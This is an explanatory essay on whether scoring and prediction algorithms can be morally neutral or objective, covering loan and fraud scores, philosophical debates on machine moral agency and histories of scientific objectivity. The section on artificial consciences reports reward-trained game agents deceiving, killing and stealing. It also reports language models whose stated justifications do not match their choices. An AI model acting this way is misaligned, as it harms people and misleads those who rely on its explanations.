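# Whether data-science algorithms can be morally neutral, and why amoral performance is not objectivity

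## What it means to call an algorithm neutral, amoral or objective

An algorithm is a set of precise instructions for carrying out a well-defined task. In arguments about data science, the word usually means, more narrowly, a program that scores, ranks, predicts or decides, using a formula that either a person fixed in advance or the program derived from past records. Banks use such programs to choose borrowers, some American courts use them to estimate which defendants will reoffend, and employers use them to sort applications. Many people call the results neutral or objective because emotion and favouritism don't affect a calculation. Critics reply that people decide what the calculation is for, which records it uses and which mistakes to tolerate, and that these decisions reflect their values.

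Companies that sell scores often call them neutral or objective. FICO advertises its credit score, which 90% of the top American lenders use, as an "objective measure of credit risk", and in a white paper it attributes the score to "neutral objective factors". On myFICO, its consumer site, it says that scoring lets lenders focus on the facts rather than "their personal feelings". The mathematician Cathy O'Neil called an algorithm "an opinion embedded in math" in a short talk for the RSA, a British charity. All of these descriptions can be true of the same score, because a formula may keep a loan officer's feelings out of a decision and still contain somebody else's opinion about what a good borrower is.

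The arithmetic can also be simple. In *Weapons of Math Destruction, Ten Years On* (2026), an interview on the Super Data Science Podcast, O'Neil points out that some of the risk scores judges have used in sentencing are calculated just by adding up the points on a questionnaire.

### How people build a data-driven program

In *Why We Need Accountable Algorithms* (2017), an essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound, O'Neil describes an algorithm as a system "trained on historical data and optimized to some definition of success". Her example is cooking the family dinner. The data are the ingredients in her kitchen and the time she has to cook, though she deliberately leaves out ramen noodles and sprinkles. She counts a meal as a success if her children ate their vegetables. Her children would define success differently, and using their definition would lead to very different meals over time.

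O'Neil's definition fits some programs better than others. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness and machine learning by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, distinguishes three kinds of automation. Software can apply written rules, such as an agency's conditions for a benefit; imitate past human judgements, as an automatic essay grader does; or apply rules that a computer extracted from recorded outcomes, such as which borrowers repaid. Written rules need no training data, so the definition covers them only loosely, though somebody still had to decide what the rules were for.

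When a program learns from data, its builders first choose what it should predict, which data scientists call the target variable. This is easy for a spam filter because people roughly agree on which messages are spam, as *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) observes, but a company that wants software to find good employees has to invent the category. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note in the *Introduction* to their textbook that lenders likewise created the concept of creditworthiness to decide whom to lend to, and that it is not an intrinsic property of a person.

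When data on what matters is unavailable, as it often is, an algorithm's builders use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. They might use arrests as a proxy for crime, or the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for how much care the patient needs. For *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare about how they make this choice. Participants weighed validity, meaning whether the target measures what it should, against how well a model could predict the target, how simple it was, how easily it could be used elsewhere and what it cost to maintain. They were often willing to compromise on validity. Several were stricter about accuracy, and one let a project go ahead only if the model reached 0.7 on a standard measure of how well scores separate two groups, where guessing earns 0.5. The researchers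 recruited participants from their own professional networks, so the interviews show how such choices are made but not how common each one is.

The program learns from past cases, called its training data. Somebody has to decide which facts about each case to include, and a small decision can change the result a lot. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) gives the example of software that forecasts crime hot spots from the types and locations of past crimes. If its designers also include the value of the damage, the hot spots shift to business districts and financial centres. The example is hypothetical, but the shift seems hard to avoid.

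Next the builders fit a model, which is a formula with adjustable numbers. The fitting procedure makes a quantity called the objective function as large or as small as it can. Suppose the formula predicts each past borrower's chance of default, p, and y is 1 for borrowers who defaulted and 0 for the rest. One simple objective function is the sum of (y − p)² over all the borrowers. The computer adjusts the numbers little by little until that sum stops shrinking.

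Anything the objective function omits has no influence on the result. Michael Kearns, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told the journalist Daniel Akst that computers follow their instructions exactly, "nothing more and nothing less". He gives the example of a lending model fitted for accuracy alone. The most accurate model might wrongly reject Black applicants at twice the rate of white ones, although nobody asked for that, and the remedy is to add a limit on the disparity to the goal. A less serious failure occurred in an essay grader built by one of the people Guerdan and colleagues interviewed. It marked essays from one to six, and its makers had adopted the most prominent metric in the research literature. The model that did well on that metric never gave a six, and some students who refused to accept this resubmitted their essays thirty times or more. *Machine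 Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) makes the general point that the program optimises a single number, while the institution that runs it wants precision, equity between groups, stability over time and an acceptable cost.

A fitted model produces scores, and somebody has to set the threshold above which the organisation acts on them. The organisation can then make a false positive, by acting on a case that did not warrant it, or a false negative, by failing to act on one that did. O'Neil describes a group in California that wanted a program to decide which calls to a child-abuse hotline justified sending a caseworker. In that setting, a false positive puts an innocent family under suspicion and may end with a child taken from home, while a false negative leaves an abused child where they are. The group could not send someone to every call, so it had to decide how many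 mistakes of one kind it would accept to avoid one of the other.

Acting on the scores also changes the next batch of data. If police patrol the streets where a program predicts crime, they will make arrests there. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan warn that the prediction will then look correct even if it came from a flaw in the records.

### Three questions about one loan score

Someone who asks whether an algorithm is neutral could be asking whether it makes moral judgements, whether anyone's values shaped it, or whether its output deserves the trust that people give to an impartial finding. The answers can differ for the same algorithm, as a simple loan score shows.

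*Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a worked example from the free machine-learning library scikit-learn, uses the records of 1,000 German borrowers, 700 of them good risks and 300 bad. The model estimates each applicant's chance of being a bad risk, and by default the software labels an applicant bad if the estimate is above 0.5. But the data come with a cost table in which granting a bad loan costs the lender five times as much as turning away a good customer.

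That ratio moves the threshold. If p is the chance that an applicant will default, lending costs 5p on average and refusing costs 1 − p. The lender does better to refuse whenever 5p is greater than 1 − p, which is to say whenever p is above one sixth. If the two mistakes cost the same, the line would fall at one half. So an applicant with a 30% chance of default gets the loan under equal costs and a refusal at five to one, and the model's estimate of that applicant is the same in both cases. (One sixth is the right answer only if the estimates are accurate as probabilities. When scikit-learn's software searched the data for the cheapest cut-off, it arrived at 0.03, and the cost on a separate set of test borrowers fell from 209 units to 143.)

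Nothing in this calculation is a moral judgement. The 5 is an input, and the program would run the same way with a 1 or a 50. The fitting step makes no moral judgement either. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that learning algorithms have no general way to tell a pattern worth knowing, such as the link between smoking and cancer, from a stereotype, such as girls liking pink, because the distinction depends on social norms and moral judgements. Calling such a program "amoral" means that it operates without moral judgement, not that it acts wrongly.

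The example still depends on value judgments. The five-to-one ratio counts only the lender's losses. It includes the interest missed by refusing a good borrower, but not the harm to that borrower. Including that harm would raise the threshold. People also choose which facts the model uses. The example uses all twenty facts the German table holds about each borrower, including age, personal status and whether the person is a foreign worker, while FICO leaves age, marital status, race and income out of its score.

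Wanting one's money back is arguably ordinary prudence rather than an ethical stance, so "value-laden" has to cover choices that people make for commercial or political reasons as well as moral ones. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) uses a still broader definition, on which every technical choice promotes some feature that the builders think desirable. Even a preference for programs that use little computing power then counts as a value. A program can be value-laden in this sense without having anything wrong with it. O'Neil's claim that no algorithm is morally neutral is stronger and needs its own argument.

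One reason to trust the loan score is that it is consistent. Two clerks who enter the same application into the same fitted model get the same answer, whatever they think of the applicant. Loan officers cannot guarantee that. Automation may also improve the decisions themselves. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan cite a 2002 study in which automated underwriting of loans was both more accurate and less racially disparate. But decisions can be consistent and still have no good reason behind them. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives the example of a coach who always picks the track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers.

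American lending law already allows this mixture. The Federal Reserve's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2003) defines a credit scoring system as one that evaluates applicants "mechanically". To qualify as statistically sound, the system must also serve the "legitimate business interests of the creditor", which include keeping bad debts down in line with the creditor's "business judgment". Any other way of evaluating applicants is a "judgmental system", including a mechanical formula that nobody has validated. The regulation also forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex or marital status, even if doing so would make a formula more accurate. The drafters evidently saw no contradiction in a procedure that runs without discretion, serves a commercial purpose and operates within moral limits set by a legislature.

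Part of the confusion comes from the word "objective", which means a goal as a noun and impartial as an adjective. Having a goal does not make a program impartial, just as having a monthly quota does not make a salesman's advice impartial. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes an assumption from the early decades of computing that mixes the two meanings by treating a program that learns to maximise an "objective function" as an "objective arbiter" of quality.

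People also wrongly infer one of the three answers from another. The loan score makes no moral judgement, but values still shaped it, because the cost table reflects the lender's priorities. It is also a mistake to conclude that nobody should trust an algorithm because values shaped it. Smoke alarm makers set their alarms to go off too easily because they would rather wake a family for burnt toast than let one sleep through a fire. The alarms are still a good guide to smoke, even though that value shaped their design.

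Each of these questions needs different evidence. Philosophical argument and mathematics can show what is possible in principle, such as whether any program could avoid choosing between two kinds of error, but they cannot show how often a given bank's score is wrong. That requires measuring the particular system, and the result holds only for that system at that time. Experiments and surveys show what people believe about algorithms and how they behave around them, but a finding that most people think a score is objective does not establish that it is. Inquiries and courts examine, one case at a time, who chose the threshold, who knew about the errors and who ought to have stopped them.

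## Whether an algorithm can make a moral judgement

Hardly anyone disputes that a simple loan-scoring program is amoral, because neither fitting the formula nor using it involves weighing right against wrong. People do disagree about programs that contain some representation of right and wrong, or that can discuss the subject at length.

"Amoral" differs from both "immoral" and "value-free", though people sometimes use it as if it meant one of them. "Immoral" usually implies that whoever broke a moral standard could have known better, and a value-free program would be one that nobody's values had shaped. A program can be amoral whatever its effects or its makers' intentions.

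Software that makes no moral judgements can still depend on one that a person made. Carissa Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, gives the example of some American for-profit colleges that charge high fees for diplomas that, she reports, leave people no better off in the job market than if they had never gone to college. To find applicants, the colleges' algorithms look for people in the poorest postal codes who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans, or whose searches suggest post-traumatic stress. The software is amoral because it does not consider whether it is right to prey on such people. But somebody made a moral judgement before the software ran, by deciding that desperate people would make good customers.

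Designers can also build good intentions into a machine. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (Swoboda and Lauwaert, 2024) uses the philosopher James Moor's example of a cash machine. The machine deals honestly with customers, showing the right balance and paying out what they ask for, but nothing inside it represents honesty. Moor calls it an implicit ethical agent. An explicit ethical agent would work from internal representations of moral concepts, and a full ethical agent would also have consciousness, intentions and free will, as an ordinary adult does. Much of the dispute about algorithms is about whether anything can be an explicit ethical agent without being a full one. Swoboda and Lauwaert think this is possible, while Véliz thinks the two categories are the same.

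### Véliz's argument from sentience

Philosophers of mind use the word "zombie" for an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one, but has no experiences. Véliz asks what follows if such a creature gives to charity, breaks promises and insults people, all without ever feeling guilt, sympathy or pain. She calls it a moral zombie, and she thinks algorithms already resemble one in some of their tasks, since they help determine who gets hired, sacked or jailed and feel nothing about it. Her argument that neither is a moral agent runs roughly as follows:

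1. A moral agent can govern itself in response to moral reasons, and is answerable to others for what it does.
2. Both of these take moral understanding, such as an understanding of what it means to hurt someone.
3. Only a sentient being, one that can feel pleasure and pain, has that understanding.
4. Algorithms are not sentient.
5. So algorithms are not moral agents.

Véliz considers eight things philosophers have meant by "autonomy" and keeps two, self-government and responsiveness to reasons. She rejects independence from human help, for instance, because tornadoes have it too. A robot might offer to carry a stranger's groceries, but in her view the stranger's struggle is only an instruction to the robot, which has no desires and does not know what aching arms feel like. The robot is also not answerable to anyone. People wronged by an algorithm seek redress from those who designed and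 ran it, and would not think of punishing the program.

Véliz's argument depends mostly on the claim that understanding requires sentience. She thinks an agent needs some experience of pleasure and pain, which people draw on when they imagine the consequences of an act and recoil. The agent need not have felt every kind of pain, since someone who has never given birth can still sympathise with a woman in labour. She also follows David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher, in holding that beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally. For an entity without feelings, she writes, values could be no more than "items on a list", perhaps each with a numerical weight. She admits she can't prove that algorithms feel nothing, but says the same is true of rocks, and she puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that algorithms do feel.

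One objection is that if a machine behaved in every way like a moral agent, nothing would be missing. Véliz replies that a machine's instructions are only proxies for moral reasons, and that proxies fail. A programmer who wanted a machine to avoid causing suffering might tell it never to make people cry, but it would then refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer could add an exception for vaccines, but there would always be another case that nobody had thought of. This argument is persuasive for machines that follow explicit rules, but it doesn't obviously apply to every machine that lacks feelings, because a machine need not work that way.

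Véliz also replies that if people treat algorithms as moral agents, those who built and deployed them will escape blame. That is a good reason to be careful about calling algorithms moral agents, but a weaker reason to think they aren't. Véliz would probably not accept this distinction, since she treats the question of who counts as a moral agent as a practical one from the start.

Véliz also uses psychopaths to argue that greater intelligence alone would not make algorithms moral agents. Some psychopaths have a higher IQ than most people and can accurately report what others think is wrong, yet they feel no remorse, and several philosophers deny that they are full moral agents. But psychopaths do feel pleasure and pain, so Véliz says that sentience is necessary but not sufficient for moral agency, and that moral emotions such as guilt may also be necessary. The example therefore supports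 her claim that intelligence is not enough, but it cannot show that an intelligent machine would fail to be a moral agent because it lacked sentience.

### The case for moral agency without consciousness

Jen Semler gives the fullest reply in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025). Semler, whose doctoral thesis Véliz co-supervised, imagines a team that tries to build a robot with every capacity a moral agent needs except conscious experience of any kind. Semler looks for the point where the project would fail.

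The robot would have to act, which on the standard view means that its beliefs, desires and intentions cause what it does. Semler argues that these states need not feel like anything. A woman who packs her passport for Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but has no particular experience of believing it. Someone can likewise want a whiteboard marker without any feeling of wanting it.

An algorithm would also need moral concepts. Pain seems to be the hardest case, but one can learn much of the concept without feeling pain, including that people in pain want it to stop, that it changes how they behave, and that causing it is bad. Semler thinks that knowing this would be enough to work out one's obligations, even for something that had never been hurt.

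Next, the robot must respond to moral reasons. Semler divides this into noticing a morally relevant fact, counting it for or against an act, and changing course when the facts change. Suppose a man can take a quick route home that will injure a bystander or a slower one that will injure nobody. He has to notice the bystander, count the injury against the quick route, and be ready to take that route if the bystander moves away. Véliz says that an agent has to feel the pull of a reason to change course. Semler agrees that people often feel it, but points out that they also reason their way to decisions without it, and that feelings such as fear or self-interest regularly push them towards the wrong choice.

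Véliz's argument is strongest on the last point, understanding. Semler adopts an account by the philosopher Alison Hills, on which a person who understands why something is wrong can follow an explanation of it, put the explanation in their own words and apply it to similar cases. None of that seems to require experience. Semler responds to the idea that an agent needs at least a little experience to build on by arguing that people's own experience often helps them less than they suppose. Having been sad does not equip someone to understand depression, and people can see why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer without having any idea what suffering is like for an octopus.

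The octopus example is not decisive, because everyone who reaches that conclusion has felt pain and may be generalising from it. Semler concedes that the people in these examples are all conscious, and that the claim that something could have moral understanding without consciousness is partly speculative, since nothing in existence does. Given the argument, though, Véliz's side has to explain why knowing that pain is bad falls short of understanding that it is wrong to cause it.

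It's hard to see what evidence could settle whether moral agency requires experience. Semler imagines a zombie, a being without experiences, that has harmed someone, can explain why the act was wrong and offers compensation. Semler sees no reason to excuse it from responsibility. Véliz concludes that a very similar creature has no idea what it did. According to *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026), zombies show that moral reasoning, intentions and reflection do not logically presuppose experience. Someone can still insist that only a being with experiences truly owns its moral conduct, and no observation will prove that person wrong, because the dispute is over what ought to count as a complete moral agent.

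This question matters less for algorithms now in use than one might expect. In a January 2025 thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler argues that AI systems could in principle be moral agents but that existing ones were not. Semler considered language models and programs that learn by trial and error, and found that they lacked mental states, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding. Both kinds of system have advanced a long way since, so the conclusion applies to older models.

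Keshet's *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about language models without appealing to sentience. A language model computes how likely each possible next word is and usually picks among the likely ones at random, a step called sampling. Keshet denies that this random picking amounts to choice. He argues that people give the model's words their meaning, and that the model doesn't commit itself to what it produces or produce it for reasons.

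Some of the disagreement is also about what "artificial moral agent" means. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that several authors use the term in a sense taken from software engineering, where an "agent" is just a program that acts on its surroundings. Questions of rights and responsibility do not arise for such an agent.

### Experiments with an artificial conscience

Swoboda and Lauwaert define values by what they do, which is to rank the available options and move someone to pick the top one. A cook who values time, for example, makes a sandwich instead of risotto. They say that a program embodies honesty, whether or not it feels anything, if it contains a model that ranks options according to honesty and it reliably acts on that ranking.

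Researchers have built programs to make moral judgements, mostly while playing text-based games. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) used 25 adventure games from Infocom, a 1980s games company. Students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of the games' code, marking morally relevant events and rating their severity from one to three. They gave theft a two and murder a three. In walkthroughs by expert players, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral.

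The researchers then gave a game-playing program an "artificial conscience". The program estimates a value Q for each action, roughly the number of points likely to follow from it. A separate language model, trained on people's judgements of everyday situations, scores how immoral the action is when written as a short sentence beginning with "I". If the score is above a threshold, the program subtracts 10 from Q. Suppose Q is 6 for stealing a lantern and 1 for leaving it. If stealing scores above the threshold, the penalty lowers its Q to −4, and the program leaves the lantern.

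On average, the conscience cut the immorality score from 3.13 to 1.90 per playthrough, while the share of available points the program earned fell only from 3.68% to 3.64%. But neither version got far into the games. Experts who finished them had an immorality score of 14.12, so a program good enough to win might have to give up many more points to avoid immoral actions.

In 2023, Pan and colleagues released MACHIAVELLI, a larger benchmark of 134 choose-your-own-adventure stories with labels for deception, killing, stealing and other wrongs. In one scene, the player has been cornered by a masked hunter and killing him earns an achievement, so a program trained only to collect achievements is rewarded for killing him. Swoboda and Lauwaert used the published results to compare agents with and without a moral component. The agent with an artificial conscience behaved better in ten categories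 of wrongdoing but worse in deception, betrayal and trespassing. They suspect it did worse on deception because that label includes white lies, which the conscience's training data do not clearly mark as wrong.

In "ethical prompting", a language model is instructed to be kind, not to lie or steal, and not to be greedy for power before it plays the game. With this instruction, GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, did slightly worse on deception and better on everything else. It behaved best when it was also instructed not to care about achievements.

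In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran similar agents on ten of the games, using Llama 2, a small open model, instead of GPT-4. They scored each agent's violations on a scale where an agent that picks its actions at random scores 100.

| Agent | Points earned (% of those available) | Ethical violations (random = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 11.98 | 100 |
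| Trained for reward only | 29.67 | 162.05 |
| Trained for reward, with artificial conscience | 27.65 | 105.70 |
| Language model | 12.84 | 103.58 |
| Language model with ethical prompt | 12.39 | 96.98 |

The conscience removed most of the harm that training for reward had added, and lowered the agent's score by about two points out of thirty. It even reduced deception, which had increased in the results that Swoboda and Lauwaert examined. Still, the agent with a conscience did about as much wrong as one choosing at random, which is a low standard. The ethical prompt made only a small difference to Llama 2.

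These results show that designers can put a moral ranking into a program and that the ranking changes what the program does. But the details of the design suggest that the program isn't making moral judgements. In Hendrycks and colleagues' formula, the immorality score depends only on the wording of the action, so shooting a murderer in self-defence and shooting a passer-by get the same score if the command is worded the same way. Whatever one thinks about consciousness, this would not count as moral judgement on Semler's account of responding to reasons, because the score does not change when the morally relevant facts do.

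The program also does not choose its own conscience. Hendrycks and colleagues replaced the first one with a model trained on utilitarian judgements, which estimates how pleasant a situation is. The overall immorality score rose from 1.90 to 2.44, but the score for the gravest acts fell from 0.054 to 0.040. Somebody has to decide whether fewer petty thefts are worth a few more killings, and in this experiment only the researchers could. Mujtaba and colleagues showed that the same weighting method also works in reverse. When they set it to favour the opposite values, it pushed an agent with a conscience back towards wrongdoing.

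So the artificial conscience looks like a richer objective function. Strictly, the penalty leaves the game's rewards alone and changes how the program chooses, but the program is still maximising a number that people put together. Children also get their consciences largely from parents and teachers, but a grown child can decide that the parents were wrong, and these game-playing programs can't do anything similar. Swoboda and Lauwaert could accept all of this, because they claim only that such agents are explicit ethical agents, which can "do ethics" in the way that a computer plays chess.

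### When a model learns from written moral principles

Some developers now train language models to criticise and revise their own answers using written principles. This is closer to judging than subtracting ten points is, because the model can apply a principle to a case that nobody foresaw and explain the result. Véliz wrote in 2021 that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, and that people can only program it. That claim is harder to defend for a model whose behaviour changes when someone gives it a paragraph of moral advice, although the two sides dispute whether this change amounts to persuasion.

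Some evidence suggests that the values are present inside the model and not just in its wording. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which a simple linear formula could identify basic moral categories from a model's internal activity. But representing a value is not the same as making a moral judgement. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that good answers to moral problems do not show that a model understands or cares about them. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) tested 13 models and found that some gave high-minded justifications that their choices did not live up to.

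For Véliz, a model trained on principles is as amoral as a loan score, because the principles are just a longer list of items and the values in them belong to whoever wrote them. Keshet would also call the model amoral, since training on principles does not turn its outputs into commitments. Semler thinks "amoral" describes what models can do now and could stop being true of later ones. Until then, Semler argues, it is wrong to delegate moral decisions to AI even if its answers are reliable, because what should have been somebody's moral action becomes "mere behaviors". Swoboda and Lauwaert use "amoral" for agents that pursue only reward, and would not apply it to a model that reliably acts on the principles it has learned.

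*Meta-ethics and AI* proposes a test that does not depend on consciousness. A system may count as having its own ethics when moral reasoning, intention and reflection explain its conduct better than outside rules or training alone. This test is hard for a model trained on written principles to pass, because its training is the obvious explanation for nearly everything it does. A model that gave good reasons for rejecting one of its principles and then acted accordingly would be a better candidate, but its developers would probably treat that behaviour as a fault and remove it through further training.

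## Which kinds of objectivity a machine can supply

Calling a score objective can mean that it is free from moods and favouritism, that it is accurate, that no values went into it, or that it would stand up to criticism. A program that makes no moral judgements may produce scores that are objective only in the first sense.

### How machines came to stand for objectivity

The idea that a machine deserves trust because it has no will of its own took hold in the nineteenth century. In *Objectivity* (2007), the historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison traced it through scientific atlases, the books of pictures that teach students what a healthy liver or a typical crystal looks like. They found that atlas makers had followed three ideals.

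In the eighteenth century, the ideal was "truth-to-nature", which meant drawing a perfect specimen. An anatomist would carefully copy a skeleton and then correct its cracked rib, because he wanted to show the human skeleton in general rather than one man's. But as the number of scientists grew, they corrected nature in different and sometimes contradictory ways.

From about the 1830s, many scientists tried to keep their own influence out of the images they made. Under this ideal, "mechanical objectivity", a device or a fixed procedure produces the image and the scientist leaves its faults uncorrected. Galison (2015), in *The Journalist, the Scientist, and Objectivity*, gives the example of Otto Funke, a Leipzig physiologist of the 1850s. Funke drew crystals with the yellowed edges and distorted corners he saw through his microscope, even though he knew the crystals themselves did not have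 them. In the twentieth century, scientists added to the earlier ideals "trained judgement", which relies on experts who have learned through long practice to sort patterns and discount the faults of their instruments.

Mechanical objectivity was never the same as accuracy. Some atlas makers printed crude photographs instead of better drawings because no artist had interfered with the photographs. In *The Image of Objectivity* (1992), Daston and Galison write that machines offered scientists "freedom from will". A camera deserves no credit for patience or honesty because it can't be impatient or dishonest, but that is why it appealed to scientists who doubted their own self-control. People who praise an algorithm for having no feelings are making much the same argument, but even with a camera, someone had to choose which specimen to photograph.

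Angèle Christin's *From daguerreotypes to algorithms* (2016) uses the three ideals to examine what people claim for machines and for human experts. In a benefits office, for instance, a manager who says that a fraud score reveals each claimant's real risk is claiming something like truth-to-nature. A manager who says that no caseworker influenced the score is appealing to mechanical objectivity. An experienced investigator who overrules the score is relying on trained judgement.

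Galison, in *Algorists Dream of Objectivity*, uses the name "algorists" for people who think human judgement itself violates objectivity. He quotes Anne Milgram, a former attorney general of New Jersey, who complained that judges assess risk "subjectively" and wanted an "objective measure of risk" to guide them. He also describes a 1996 review by the psychologists William Grove and Paul Meehl of 136 studies that predicted outcomes such as reoffending and success at college. In 128 of the studies, a formula was at least as accurate as expert judgement. Grove and Meehl concluded that continuing to rely on the experts was unethical.

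Galison replies that the sciences tried doing without judgement and often became less accurate as a result. From the 1930s, trained observers sorted the spectra of stars more accurately and consistently than any set of rules could, and doctors later did the same with recordings of brain activity. These examples show that removing judgement and getting the right answer are separate goals, though they are old and don't show that an expert would still beat a program trained on thousands of labelled recordings. Grove and Meehl's evidence also supports the distinction. They prefer formulas because they are more accurate, which researchers establish by comparing predictions with what happened, not by checking that nobody interfered with them.

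### Why institutions under suspicion turn to numbers

The historian Theodore Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, argues that officials usually give up their own discretion because other people distrust them. His simplest example is income tax. A body of wise experts might set each person's tax more fairly than the rules do, but taxpayers would soon suspect the experts of abusing their power. American accountants faced similar pressure in the 1920s and 1930s. Some of their leaders argued that a company's figures mislead without an expert's interpretation, but regulators wanted standard categories and largely got them.

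The US Army Corps of Engineers developed cost-benefit analysis under the same kind of pressure. A 1936 law required the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits would exceed its costs before anyone could authorise construction. Electricity companies and railways, which disliked competition from public dams and canals, then attacked its figures in Congress. The worst fight was over a dam on the Kings River in California, which both the Corps and another agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, wanted to build. Under a presidential directive, the choice was to depend on whether the dam would do more for irrigation or for flood control, but the agencies' different methods of measuring this gave contradictory answers. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the open fighting lasted more than a decade.

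Afterwards, the government pushed all its agencies towards uniform methods and hired economists to apply them. Porter describes the economists' influence as "grounded in a presumption of impotence", because people accept it only as long as they believe the economists are following rules. Groups whose members trust one another need such rules less. According to *In Numbers We Trust*, an Issues in Science and Technology review of one of Porter's books, leading high-energy physicists depend more on personal assessments of each other than on formal checks.

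Credit scoring fits Porter's account well. *The Long History of Algorithmic Fairness* (Ochigame, 2020) describes how Fair, Isaac & Company, now FICO, appealed to statistical objectivity in the 1970s to defend its scorecards against a proposed extension of anti-discrimination law that would have banned the scorecards. Similarly, when civil rights and feminist activists objected to insurers' pricing, insurers promoted "actuarial fairness", the idea that each person should pay for her own risk, and presented it as a technical matter that activists could not understand. By the early 1980s, insurers had defeated a federal bill that would have made them charge men and women the same.

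This history explains why an institution would want people to think its figures are objective, but it does not show that the figures are wrong. A company with a strong motive to advertise its accuracy may also be accurate.

### Eight tests for one fraud score

In *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity*, the philosopher Heather Douglas (2004) distinguishes eight senses in which people call a result objective. In each sense, they are asking others to trust the result, but for a different reason. Douglas includes only senses that people can check in practice, and she treats each as a matter of degree. She argues that none of them reduces to another, so a result that is objective in one sense is not necessarily objective in another.

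A benefits office might use a program trained on the files of past investigations to give every claimant a fraud score from 0 to 100, and send an investigator to anyone who scores above 70. The table applies Douglas's tests to this score.

| Sense of objectivity | Test | What would show it for the fraud score | Does amoral operation guarantee it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulable | Can people use the result to get other things done reliably? | Investigators who follow the score find more fraud than those who pick files at random. | No |
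| Convergent | Do independent methods reach the same result? | Bank records that the program never used point to the same people. | No |
| Detached | Did everyone involved keep their wishes from taking the place of evidence? | Neither the designers nor the past investigators saw fraud just because they expected it. | Only for the clerk running the program |
| Value-free | Did all values stay out of the reasoning? | The office chose 70 without caring more about one kind of mistake than another. | No |
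| Value-neutral | Does the result take a balanced position among defensible values? | The office considered both public money and the distress of innocent claimants. | No |
| Procedural | Does everyone who follows the procedure get the same result? | Two clerks enter the same file and get the same score. | Yes, if the formula is fixed |
| Concordant | Do competent observers agree? | Caseworkers who read the file without seeing the score reach the same view. | No |
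| Interactive | Has the result survived open criticism from a varied group? | Claimants and outside statisticians have examined the formula, and the office has answered their objections. | No |

Two clerks get the same answer from the program because its formula is fixed, not because it is amoral. A program that scored claimants at random would be just as amoral, but it would give the clerks different answers. The program has no feelings, so it can't do a claimant a favour or hold a grudge. This protection starts only once the data are in, because a clerk who likes a claimant can still record a late form as on time.

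A score can also be consistent and wrong every time. Suppose the office's housing register lists the rent of some flats by the week, while the tenants declare theirs by the month. The program treats the mismatch as a sign of lying and adds 40 points. If two hundred honest tenants live in these flats and the extra points push them all above 70, anyone who runs the program will get the same two hundred false accusations, so running it again won't reveal the mistake. Caseworkers reading the files themselves would be less consistent, since some would notice the mistake and others would miss it, but their disagreement would give the office a reason to look again.

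A second program wouldn't help either if it used the same register. Douglas similarly points out that a thermometer's Celsius reading always matches its Fahrenheit reading because a fixed formula converts one into the other, so the match doesn't show that the thermometer works. An infrared scan is a better check because its result could have been different. In the Kings River dispute, the two methods really were separate, and they led to opposite conclusions even though each agency could say that it had followed its own rules.

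The three tests that concern values are easy to confuse. Detachment rules out believing something because one wants it to be true, which Douglas regards as good sense. Value-freedom bans values from every part of the reasoning. Douglas would drop it as an ideal, because it is not irrational to treat some mistakes as more serious than others, and because scientists who hide such decisions make them harder to examine. Balance between values is useful where the disagreement is legitimate, as between people who want industrial jobs and people who fear the pollution. It doesn't help when one side is racist, because a fraud policy halfway between a racist one and a fair one would still be partly racist.

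Agreement between observers differs from sameness across users because observers judge for themselves, whereas two clerks who run the same program don't each form an opinion. But independent observers may share a prejudice, which is one reason Douglas also values open argument among people who differ. That test still depends on whom the office includes. If it consults only fraud investigators, it may never hear about the weekly rents.

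Douglas thinks that nineteenth-century mechanical objectivity combined several of these senses. Scientists wanted everyone to follow the same rules and restrain themselves, and they believed that interpretation would make their results less reliable. That belief was sometimes true, but it needed separate evidence. A benefits office likewise needs separate evidence to conclude that "the score is right" from the fact that "no caseworker can influence the score".

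### What consistency is worth

Consistency and freedom from favouritism are still valuable, especially where officials are arbitrary. The mathematician Charles Babbage, whom Daston and Galison quote, praised machines in the nineteenth century as a check on "the inattention, the idleness, or the dishonesty of human agents". An official has much less room to demand a bribe or invent a reason to refuse a rival if a formula makes the decision and other people can repeat the calculation.

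Officials don't have to be corrupt for this to matter. In *The Greatest Number*, an interview in the magazine Triple Canopy, Porter says that people who distribute help at their own discretion may respond to the suffering they see nearby and neglect people elsewhere. This can happen without ill will, and it is especially bad for anyone whom others see as different. A recent immigrant may have good reason to prefer a rigid rule to a kind official who favours his neighbours.

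A written rule is also easier to challenge than a hunch. Douglas notes that setting up a procedure can bring the values behind it into the open, though it can't guarantee that they are balanced. Once the benefits office has set its threshold at 70, critics can ask why it did not choose 80, which they could hardly do if twenty caseworkers each decided by instinct.

The office loses this advantage if it keeps the formula secret. Galison compares secret sentencing software to the photographic film physicists used to record particles after the Second World War. Kodak and Ilford would not disclose what was in the film, so the physicists could never be completely sure they understood what they were recording. A defendant has more at stake, and if the formula is a trade secret, the defence can confirm that it gives the same answer twice but can't examine how it produced that answer.

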